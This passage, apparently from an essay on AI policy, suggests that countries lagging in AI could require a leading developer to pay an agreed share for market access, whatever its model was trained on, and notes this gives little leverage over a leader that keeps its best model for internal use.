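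AI rivals could borrow this approach. A group of countries could make access to their markets conditional on paying the agreed share, regardless of what the leader's model had learned from. A laggard that contributed data or research to a common pool would struggle to prove that the model had depended on its contribution, and under this rule it would not have to. The countries would have leverage over a leader that wanted to sell in their markets, but little over one that kept its best model for its own use.
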